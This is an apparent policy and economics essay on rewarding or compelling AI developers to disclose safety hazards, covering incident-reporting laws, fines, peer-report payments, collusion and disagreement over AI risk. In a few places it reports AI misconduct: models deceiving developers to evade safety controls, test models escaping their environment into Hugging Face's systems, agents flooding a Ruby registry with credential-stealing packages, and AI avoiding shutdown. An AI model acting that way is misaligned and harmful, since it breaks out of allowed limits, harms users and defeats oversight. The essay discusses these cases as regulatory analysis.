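| **California, SB 53** | Already in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
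| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Already in force | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's deadlines come from Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, and its fine comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's deadlines and fines come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and its starting date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's deadlines come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, and its fines and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU fine is the maximum that Article 101 of the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose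 models.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of these models must still report incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to the larger companies.

None of these laws pays developers for disclosure. New York instead charges large developers for the cost of running its oversight office. The laws do reduce some of the risks of reporting. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) suggests also rewarding providers for reports, for example through a safe harbour like the one in aviation.

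The reporting duties are also narrow. The three state laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require that someone has already suffered harm, such as a death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An H developer whose tests have revealed a serious hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone will therefore often have no incident to report.

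California's law requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. But LawAI observes that the law covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully for risks, whereas a payment for evidence would at least give it a reason to look.

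Whether developers must report an incident depends on how the rules define one. According to LawAI, in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, although it isn't clear that the law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. LawAI also says that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader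 definition of reportable incidents.

None of the three state laws requires a limited test or official approval before release. The laws mandate the reporting that Guerreiro and colleagues assume, but not the staged release they recommend.

### When a fine is enough

Suppose the law did require both developers in the running example to report evidence of a serious hazard. An H developer loses 10 by reporting. If it keeps quiet, the regulator discovers this with probability $p$ and imposes a fine $F$. Without any payment, it reports only if

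$$pF \ge 10$$

An L developer has no reason to raise a false alarm, because it would pay 4 for the inspection and receive nothing. The fine works where the flat payment failed because only an H developer has something to hide and so risks being fined. The fine's effect depends on the developers' beliefs about $p$, but not on their beliefs about each other.

When a payment depends on an inspection, the regulator checks for false alarms by examining developers that have reported a hazard and can show it their evidence. To enforce a mandate, it has to look for unreported hazards by searching the records of developers that have reported nothing, without knowing what it is looking for. The probability of discovering such a hazard could easily be 10% or less, and the fine would then have to be at least 100.

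If inspectors make mistakes, large fines may lead an L developer to report a hazard for fear of being wrongly found to have concealed one. With a fine of 100, it does so if it thinks the chance of that mistake is above 4%.

If the example's amounts are in millions of dollars, the states' fines are much too small. Even if discovery were certain, neither a first fine of 1 nor a later fine of 3 would persuade an H developer to give up 10. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, and Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that New York's original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original New York fines would have been enough to persuade the H developer if the chance of discovery was 100% for a first violation and at least one third for later ones.

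The cost of 10 is invented but not unreasonably high. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Its old models keep selling while a new one is delayed, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added. If the new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each week of delay costs the company about $1 million in sales, as much as the maximum first fine. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, a week costs about $19 million.

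The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's revenue. At $10 billion in revenue, the 3% maximum is $300 million, while a month's delay of the same kind would cost about $83 million in sales. The threat of the maximum fine would outweigh that loss if the chance of discovery were at least 28% and the duty to report clearly covered the hazard. Companies also have other reasons to report, such as avoiding the scandal if someone else reveals the incident. These reasons seem to be enough only some of the time, since OpenAI reported on Hugging Face but stayed silent about the Ruby registry.

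Regulators can raise $p$ as well as $F$. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes annual third-party audits as the significant step Illinois takes beyond California and New York. Auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need. Neither they nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make their pay depend on the result. In the Senate's text, however, the audit checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so auditors don't have to search for unreported incidents, though they may come across them.

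The regulator can also combine a mandate with a payment. It can pay up to 4 for a report of H without tempting L developers, which reduces the H developer's loss to 6. The expected fine then needs to be only 6 instead of 10. Honest H developers are still worse off than if they had found nothing. A mandate makes the two developers bear the cost of disclosure, which averages 12, rather than eliminating it.

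### A menu instead of one rule for everyone

Many economists would object to imposing the same duties on companies that differ in ways the regulator can't see. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer made this case against current AI laws, including New York's, in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026). He argued that regulators often can't observe a company's costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the company takes advantage of this. He also warned that vague rules can backfire. Companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose on merit better than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it.

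Fryer's alternative is to offer companies a choice that reveals how risky they are. According to aritang's (2026) summary, one track offers lighter regulation to companies that open themselves fully to a certified auditor. The other requires no transparency but makes companies strictly liable, with penalties equal to the actual social cost of any harm. A company with something to hide would choose liability to avoid the audit.

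Suppose the audit track costs 3, plus 30 if the auditor finds a serious hazard, and the auditor finds 80% of them. A company with a hazard expects to pay 27 on this track, so it prefers liability if it expects to cause damage of 20. A safer company that expects to cause damage of 5 prefers the audit. The regulator learns from their choices which company has the hazard, and neither company needs to think about its rivals.

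But liability is a tax on realised harm, so it has the weakness that Guerreiro and colleagues identified. If the company with the hazard is optimistic and expects damage of only 2, it still chooses liability, and the threat of a penalty gives it little reason for caution. A safe company that expects damage of 2 also chooses liability, since the audit costs 3. So the menu sorts companies partly by how confident they are. It works best if developers can pay for the harm they cause and differ mainly in what they know. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability does well when developers are much better informed than regulators, both broadly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damages. Testing and approval do better when disagreement is large or damages are hard to trace and collect.

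Some legislators have tried to reward developers for accepting private oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes SB 813, a failed California bill that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification by an approved body helps a company in court without fully protecting it. Under such schemes, developers typically choose and pay their certifiers, who may then compete by being lenient. A lenient auditor would also undermine Fryer's menu, because companies with hazards could safely choose the audit track.

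In the findings that open the RAISE Act, New York's legislators responded to the case for flexibility. They noted that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public. They concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised, and that the government needs timely incident reports to monitor emerging risks. Fryer's liability track would not provide those reports. When a company chooses it, the regulator learns that the company may have something to hide, but doesn't learn what until the harm has occurred.

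## What it costs to ensure that no honest developer loses money

Under a mandate, H developers lose money by being honest. Schemes that pay a developer according to its rival's report also sometimes leave an honest developer with a loss, because they satisfy individual rationality only on average. A regulator may want ex post individual rationality, under which no honest developer ever ends up worse off.

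The regulator may have little choice but to ensure that no honest developer loses money. If developers can withdraw after learning what their rivals reported, they will do so whenever staying would lose them money. Limited liability also stops the regulator from collecting more than a company owns. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, study regulated companies such as electric utilities. They treat a scheme under which a company loses money on average as confiscation of its property. They also limit the loss in any single outcome, because financial distress can disrupt a company's operations and embarrass its regulator.

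BIC survives the promise as long as somebody outside the industry pays for it.

### Lifting the payments

A developer can't influence its rival's report. The regulator can therefore add any amount to the developer's payment whenever the rival reports L without changing which report the developer prefers.

With no margin of error, the regulator paid a developer that reported H 12.4 if its rival also reported H and 0.4 if the rival reported L, so an H developer lost 9.6 in the second case. Suppose the regulator now adds 9.6 to a developer's payment whenever its rival reports L, whatever the developer reports. An H developer whose rival reports L then receives 10 and breaks even. Two developers that both report L now receive 9.6 each.

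The same step works for wider margins. In every row of this table, the regulator pays 10 for a report of H when the rival reports L, and nothing for a report of L when the rival reports H. The averages are per developer and hold if the first table of probabilities is correct.

| Margin of error | Payment if both report H | Payment if both report L | Average payment | Average without the guarantee |
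|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.84 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 14 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 34 | 36 | 27.6 | 13.2 |

Even developers with the most extreme beliefs gain nothing by lying. At a margin of 0.1, the most pessimistic H developer puts the chance of an H rival at 0.7. It expects to gain 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 10 − 10 = 4.2 by reporting H and 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 by reporting L. The L developer most tempted to lie puts that chance at 0.4 and expects 8.4 from either report. Developers with less extreme beliefs strictly prefer to tell the truth. The extreme types are also indifferent at the other two margins, where the H type expects 1.92 and 14.4, and the L type expects 6.72 and 18.

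No fixed payments based only on reports of H or L can be cheaper. The extra payment for reporting H is $x$ when the rival also reports H and $y$ when the rival reports L. For a given margin, honesty requires $x$ to be at least the value found earlier and $y$ to be at most its value found earlier. The guarantee requires a payment of at least 10 for reporting H when the rival reports L, and at least 0 for reporting L when the rival reports H. The payment must therefore be at least $x$ when both report H and at least $10-y$ when both report L. The table uses these minimum amounts.

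### Why better information doesn't remove the cost

Guaranteeing that no honest developer loses money also protects developers who lie. If an honest report of H always pays at least 10, so does a false one, which costs an L developer only 4. An L developer is then sure to gain at least 6 by lying, so the regulator must let it gain at least 6 on average by telling the truth. This holds even if the developers' findings are almost perfectly correlated. The average payment per developer is therefore at least 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, compared with 6 when the regulator promises only interim rationality.

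At a margin of zero, the regulator spends 19.68 on the pair, almost as much as the 20 it spent on the flat fee. In return, it now gets honest reports if the developers play the honest equilibrium. But it has to pay companies for finding nothing, which a legislature may find odd.

Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, found the same pattern in a model with one privately informed company and an outside signal related to its information. The company always keeps some rent if its profit can never be negative, however informative the signal, but a sufficiently informative signal removes the rent if only the payments to the company can't be negative. Under the 13-or-nothing scheme, the regulator never charges anyone but a developer can still lose money, so the scheme meets only the second restriction.

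Auction theorists often move between interim and ex post rationality without much comment, because the conversion is easy when bidders are independent. *Smoothed Analysis of Multi-Item Auctions with Correlated Values* (2018) describes correlated bidders as a "fundamental difference". The disclosure example shows why. If H and L developers held the same belief about the rival, the regulator could replace each uncertain payment with its average and remove the risk without changing anyone's incentives. Here the regulator can separate the two types only because they calculate different averages, so replacing the payments with averages would bring back the flat fee.

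The guarantee must also cover the largest loss from an honest report. If some H developers lose 15 by reporting, the regulator has to promise everyone 15. A false alarm costs an L developer 4, so it can be sure of gaining 11 by raising one. The regulator could instead loosen the restrictions. If they cost an H developer 7, and a false alarm still cost an L developer 4, the L developer could be sure of gaining only 3. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's regulator makes a similar compromise when the limit on losses is tight, by asking high-cost companies to produce less than would be efficient.

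### Letting honest developers lose a little

Gary-Bobo and Spiegel allow the largest permitted loss to take any value, instead of fixing it at zero. In their simplest model, the company has two possible types and there are two possible public signals. The regulator can remove all the rent if and only if the permitted loss, multiplied by a measure of correlation, is large enough. Write $m$ for the permitted loss, and $p_H$ and $p_L$ for the probabilities that H and L developers assign to an H rival. For the two developers, their condition becomes

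$$m\,\frac{p_H-p_L}{p_H} \ge 6$$

where 6 is the difference between the costs of a true report and a false alarm. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3, $m$ must be at least 9.6. With beliefs of 0.61 and 0.59, it must be at least 183. Even if an L developer were almost certain that its rival was L, $m$ couldn't be below 6.

Smaller limits still save money. These are the cheapest schemes at a margin of zero:

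| Largest loss for an honest developer | Average payment per developer | Payment to each if both report L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.84 | 9.6 |
| 1.92 | 7.92 | 7.68 |
| 5 | 7.15 | 4.6 |
| 9.6 | 6.00 | 0 |

Letting honest developers lose up to 1.92 achieves half of the possible saving. The regulator does this by subtracting 1.92 from every payment, which amounts to an entry fee. If it subtracted more, an H developer would expect to lose money, so to save more it has to raise some payments while lowering others, and each further unit of loss saves only 0.25. A regulator that could justify a small entry fee but not a large loss would do well to charge the fee.

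More signals also help reduce the loss a developer must risk. If rivals can submit many combinations of reports, Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's result implies that the smallest worst-case loss comes from rewarding a developer for only the combination that best distinguishes its type and imposing the same loss for every other combination. If an H developer gave some combination a probability of 0.5 and an L developer gave it 0.05, the H developer would need to risk only about 6.7 instead of 9.6.

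### How the guarantee makes silence profitable

The loss-free payments have a worse problem than their cost. At a margin of zero, it is an equilibrium for both developers to report L whatever they find. Each then collects 9.6. An H developer that reported H instead would receive 10 and lose all of it to restrictions, and an L developer that reported H would receive 10 and keep 6, so neither gains by changing its report.

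Joint silence also brings the developers a higher average profit than honest reporting, at 9.6 each compared with 3.84. At a margin of 0.1 the figures are 14 and 6.8, and at 0.2 they are 36 and 21.6. Both types prefer silence, so a developer would favour it without knowing its own finding. When both stay silent, the regulator pays the pair a total of 19.2, 28 or 72 in the three cases and learns nothing.

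Under the earlier schemes, the developers earned nothing if both stayed silent. They were tempted instead to agree to raise false alarms, which inspectors would eventually notice. Every loss-free scheme in this example pays them for joint silence, because the payment when both report L must be at least 9.6, and silence gives inspectors nothing to inspect.

The developers can end up there without an agreement. At a margin of zero, an H developer that expects its rival to be honest is indifferent between its two reports, so any suspicion that an H rival might keep quiet makes it prefer silence. A wider margin gives some protection. At a margin of 0.1, an H developer whose belief is 0.8 stays honest if it thinks an H rival would hide its evidence at most 12.5% of the time. At a margin of 0.2, it stays honest if it thinks this would happen at most 25% of the time. Experiments could help show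 whether people actually settle on such equilibria.

### When the developers can make a deal

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, analysed deliberate collusion between two people who tell a government how much they value a public good. Each person's value is high or low, and the two values are positively correlated. A mediator can coordinate their reports and arrange side payments, but must first persuade each person to reveal their value.

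Without collusion, the government provides the right amount of the good and leaves no one any rent. As the correlation weakens, it must offer a larger reward when both people claim a low value. This reward corresponds to the payment for two reports of L and creates the same temptation. If one person has a high value and the other a low one, they gain by both claiming a low value.

To prevent such deals, the government has to leave people with high values a positive rent, and it usually provides too little of the good. The size of the loss depends on how correlated people's values are. If the values are independent, a suitable scheme can prevent collusion at no extra cost. If they are almost perfectly correlated, the government can get close to the ideal result by providing nothing in the rare cases where the two reports differ.

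Laffont and Martimort calculate every payment in the best collusion-proof scheme for fairly weak correlation. In this scheme, a person with a low value still loses whenever the other person has a high value. The government uses this loss to make it less tempting for two people with high values to pretend that one of them has a low value. It could not impose this loss if it also promised that no honest person would ever lose.

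The two AI developers are a harder case. Suppose they can share their findings and divide the money between them. Two H developers together lose 20 by reporting H, and two L developers together lose 8. The regulator must pay at least 20 more for two reports of H than for two reports of L to stop the first pair from hiding its evidence, but at most 8 more to stop the second pair from raising false alarms, so no payments can do both. A pair that shares everything acts as one company, so payments fail for the same reason the flat fee does, with amounts twice as large. This is true with or without a no-loss guarantee.

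To give the coalition its best chance, Laffont and Martimort assume that the mediator can enforce a side contract even though no court would. Rival AI companies would probably find such a contract difficult to write and dangerous to sign, but they could jointly stay silent without one.

### Evidence from outside the pair

The regulator can avoid the equilibrium by comparing each report with something the developers don't control. Suppose an independent tester examines similar models, and its findings are related to each developer's findings in the same way as the rival's are. The regulator can then use the same loss-free payments, with the tester's finding in place of the rival's report. An H developer that hides its evidence now expects only 0.2 × 9.6 = 1.92, the same as it expects from honesty, and a small margin makes honesty strictly better whatever the other developer does. This assumes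 that the tester is honest and that the regulator knows roughly what developers believe about the tester's findings. The tester must also be well informed. If H and L developers put the chance that it finds a hazard at 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, the payments rise to 34 and 36 even with no margin of error.

Auditing pairs that both report L is another option. Suppose an audit discovers a hidden hazard with probability $p$, and the regulator then takes back the 9.6 and adds a fine $F$. An H developer whose rival always reports L gives up on silence if

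$$9.6(1-p) - pF \le 0$$

With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must be at least 86.4 to stop developers from jointly staying silent. It costs honest developers nothing, provided that auditors never wrongly accuse them. But a simple mandate with the same chance of discovery needs a fine of 100, so audits strong enough to prevent joint silence could almost enforce disclosure without payments.

A regulator might instead watch for suspiciously long runs of silence. Three honest pairs in a row would all report L only about 2% of the time under the first table, but 37% of the time under the low-hazard table. The regulator can therefore tell whether a run is suspicious only if it already knows which table is right.

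Adding developers reduces the stakes in some settings. Kosenok and Severinov (2008) cite work by McLean and Postlewaite showing that small payments are enough when each participant is "informationally small", meaning that the designer could still work out the truth quite accurately if one of them lied. A developer is informationally small if many testers can find the flaw, but not if its own logs contain the only evidence.

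Where inspectors can check reports reliably enough, the earlier scheme of paying 10 for each report that survives inspection is better than any of these. No honest developer loses money under that scheme either, but the regulator spends only 6 per developer instead of 9.84, and developers who stay silent receive nothing.

### Caps on payments

A public agency usually has a limit on what it can pay. The loss-free payments grow quickly with the margin of error, so a cap on any single payment also limits how wrong the regulator can be about developers' beliefs. Writing $d$ for the margin, the payments are

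$$10+\frac{6(0.2+d)}{0.5-2d} \quad\text{if both report H, and}\quad \frac{6(0.8-d)}{0.5-2d} \quad\text{if both report L}$$

The first is larger up to a margin of 0.175, and the second is larger after that.

| Cap on a payment | Largest margin of error | Average payment per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 70.7 |

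If payments are capped below 12.4, no scheme that protects every honest developer from losses works, even if the regulator knows the beliefs exactly. Raising the cap from 12.4 to 20 adds a good deal of tolerance for error about those beliefs, but raising it from 50 to 100 adds almost none. No cap allows a margin of 0.25.

Limits on payments or payoffs are also a problem when the designer knows the prior and types are only weakly correlated. According to Gary-Bobo and Spiegel, Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998) found that a group making a decision can't reach the efficient outcome if its members' types are nearly independent and either the payments between them or their final payoffs are bounded.

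### A fund that has to balance

An industry might prefer to run its own fund, which pays out exactly what it collects. Honest reports cost the two developers 12 on average and bring them no income. They would therefore join willingly only if disclosure also benefited them, for instance by preventing an accident that would damage the whole industry. Otherwise the fund needs an outside grant.

Even a large fixed grant can't make both developers report honestly. A developer's payments separate H from L only if $x-y$, the gap between its two extra payments for reporting H, is at least 12. When the total is fixed, any money one developer gains comes from the other, so a gap of 12 for one means a gap of −12 for the other.

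A third developer removes this obstacle because it can finance a bet between the other two. Its own report doesn't affect the bet's outcome, so paying for the bet gives it no reason to lie. Kosenok and Severinov study Bayesian schemes that balance exactly and in which everyone takes part willingly. They show that such schemes can carry out every decision rule with a nonnegative expected social surplus if and only if the distribution of types satisfies both Crémer and McLean's condition and a second condition, identifiability. With at least three participants, almost all distributions satisfy identifiability as well.

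Participants join because they expect to gain, but the one financing a bet may still lose. Guaranteeing that nobody loses makes a balanced fund much more expensive. When all three developers are H, the fund needs at least 30 for each to break even. If the grant is fixed, the fund needs 30 in every case, although honest reports cost three developers only 18 on average. *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (Severinov and Song, 2010) derives conditions for schemes that both prevent losses and balance the budget. It also gives an algorithm that checks whether a decision rule is possible under these requirements and calculates the rents.

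Exact balance is easier to achieve under interim participation. In markets where buyers' and sellers' types are independent, *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) notes that any Bayesian scheme that avoids a deficit on average can be converted into one that balances exactly every time, with the same trades, though individual traders may then lose money. Requiring both ex post rationality and dominant-strategy honesty also makes the design problem harder to compute. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether a designer can efficiently find the best exactly balanced scheme of this kind when the scheme may not choose outcomes at random. The question is open even for two participants.

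*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) shows how to balance the budget by leaving participants unsure which payment rule will apply. In its example, three people bid 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction whose organiser may not keep any money. Before the bidding, the organiser publishes two possible payment rules but not how likely each is to apply. Under the first, the winner pays 6 and the others receive 3 each, and under the second nobody pays anything. Bidders who judge the auction by the worst rule for them face the same payments as in an ordinary second-price auction, so bidding honestly remains a dominant strategy, and nobody pays more than in that auction.

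Bidders are no longer protected from loss once they know that every rule has some minimum chance of applying. In a version with three rules, each with at least a 27% chance, the winner pays 14 under one rule for an item worth 9. Odahara proves that no other rules would avoid this problem. If losing bidders must never lose money, no rule can charge them anything. Their payments must still average zero, so no rule can give them anything either, and nobody can receive the winner's payment. As the bidders' uncertainty about the rules shrinks, the payments needed for exact balance grow without limit.

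A disclosure fund would probably face this difficulty, because it would settle many reports under the same published rules, and developers could learn from past settlements how often each rule applied.

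## Whether AI developers hold a common prior

The regulator has to pay more if it allows a wide margin of error about developers' beliefs, especially when it promises that no honest developer will lose money. If AI developers shared a prior, the regulator could try to learn it and keep the margin narrow. People who work on AI plainly disagree about its dangers, but this doesn't settle whether developers share a prior, because the disagreement may come from different information. Many of the payments also depend on what a developer thinks its rival has found, which is a separate question from how dangerous AI is.

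### How far estimates of the danger differ

In 2023, a survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

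Later studies covered other outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025. They classed an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard book talk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a regularly surveyed panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, cites the forecasting site Metaculus.

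| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| **Harvard audience, March 2026** | The same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median answer 40–60% |
| **Metaculus users, March 2026** | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| **Risk specialists, late 2025** | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
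| **LEAP experts, mid-2026** | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| **LEAP experts, mid-2026** | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

Experts and superforecasters roughly agree on the smallest of these disasters, with medians of 62% and 70%, while the public's median is 35%. Opinions differ more on the largest ones. Saeri and colleagues found that their specialists mostly expected "substantial" harm, the middle of five levels, but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

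Leaders of AI companies have given numbers too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

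These statements are weak evidence about what companies believe. Nobody rewarded the speakers for accuracy, and many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A chief executive's estimate may also differ from that of the staff who decide whether to report a hazard.

### Definitions and information

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "over 10%" are compatible, because Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction within ten years and Amodei the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes.

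People with the same information can also express their uncertainty as different numbers without anyone being mistaken. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star might say 1/6, since they know of only one. If the question is whether a star could come up, another person might say 4/6, since up to four sides may have one.

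Different views on how fast AI will advance explain part of the remaining disagreement. But anyone who accepted both of the LEAP medians would presumably put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 10%, however fast they expected AI to advance. The researchers' answers covered a far wider range, although they were asked a somewhat different question.

Differences in information also contribute to experts' disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know machine learning well but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If this fully explained the disagreement, experts would agree once they had all heard the same arguments.

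### What the agreement theorem rules out

Aumann's theorem makes this expectation precise. Suppose two developers want to know whether a common training method creates a certain flaw, and both start with a 50% probability that it does. Each runs a private test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the method creates the flaw and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Developer 1 gets a positive result and raises its probability to 80%, while Developer 2 gets a negative result and lowers its probability to 20%.

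When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, so both developers return to 50%.

Now suppose that developer 2 had started at 10%. Its negative result lowers its estimate to about 3%. If each developer knows where the other started, they can again infer each other's results, which cancel out, so developer 1 returns to 50% and developer 2 to 10%. The exchange has cut the gap from 77 points to 40. The remaining 40 points come entirely from their priors, so telling each other more about these tests won't reduce the gap further.

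The general proof is short. Let $A$ be the event in question and let $C$ be everything that is common knowledge between the developers. Developer 1 could hold various pieces of private evidence consistent with $C$. But its probability for $A$ is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, $q_1$, whichever of these pieces it holds. Averaging over them gives

$$P(A \mid C) = q_1$$

The same reasoning for developer 2 gives $P(A \mid C) = q_2$. If both developers use the same prior $P$, then $q_1 = q_2$. If they use different priors, $P_1(A \mid C)$ and $P_2(A \mid C)$ can differ, so it does not follow that $q_1 = q_2$.

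Developers can agree on a risk estimate without having shared what they know. Suppose two components each have one of two equally likely settings, independent of each other, and an attack works only if the settings match. If each developer privately knows the setting of a different component, both will estimate a 50% chance that the attack works, although together they could determine whether it does. A regulator that wants evidence therefore can't stop asking for it just because the developers' risk estimates match.

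### What happens when people exchange arguments

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the closest thing to a test of the theorem using disagreements about AI risk. The project, from April and May 2023, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

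The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

Despite these differences, the groups made some similar forecasts about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median member of the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

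Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers estimated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Much of the rest seemed to come from different starting assumptions, which look a lot like priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

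This is good evidence that informed people can keep disagreeing, but weak evidence about AI companies. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters. Two companies that build similar models might disagree much less.

Saeri and colleagues ran a larger but less intensive exchange with 272 specialists, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Before each revision, the specialists saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the reasons for them. They still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record.

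At the Harvard talk, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause extinction, and a moderator raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer as before and two lowered theirs. The rise among newcomers may partly reflect deference to the speaker, but the pattern is consistent with people changing their estimates mainly when the information is new to them. Safety staff at AI companies have already heard most of these arguments.

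None of these studies can distinguish different priors from a failure to update properly. The difference hardly matters for setting payments, because developers act on their beliefs, however they formed them. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues assumes that beliefs are fixed, which fits how little people changed their views, but its assumption that developers are optimistic fits Amodei's and Musk's statements poorly.

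Close agreement doesn't prove a common prior either. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the estimates plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the models' later training. If companies draft their risk reports with such models, the reports could contain similar probabilities even when the people in charge disagree.

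### Whether to keep the assumption anyway

Morris pointed out in 1995 that the theory of rational choice derives each person's probabilities separately. Rationality alone would give people a common prior only if there were a uniquely correct distribution to hold before having any information, and nobody has shown how to find one for AI.

Shared experience can lead people with different priors to similar beliefs, as long as nobody has ruled out the truth in advance. Insurers can start with different guesses about the rate of car accidents and end up with nearly the same figures after millions of claims. Morris objects that this justifies assuming a common prior only where people have had enough experience to learn from. AI developers have plenty of experience with ordinary software bugs but none with a global catastrophe.

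Assuming a common prior is still useful in practice because it stops economists from making a payment scheme look attractive by giving the developers in their models conveniently wrong beliefs. The assumption may also be a fair approximation for companies with similar staff and methods.

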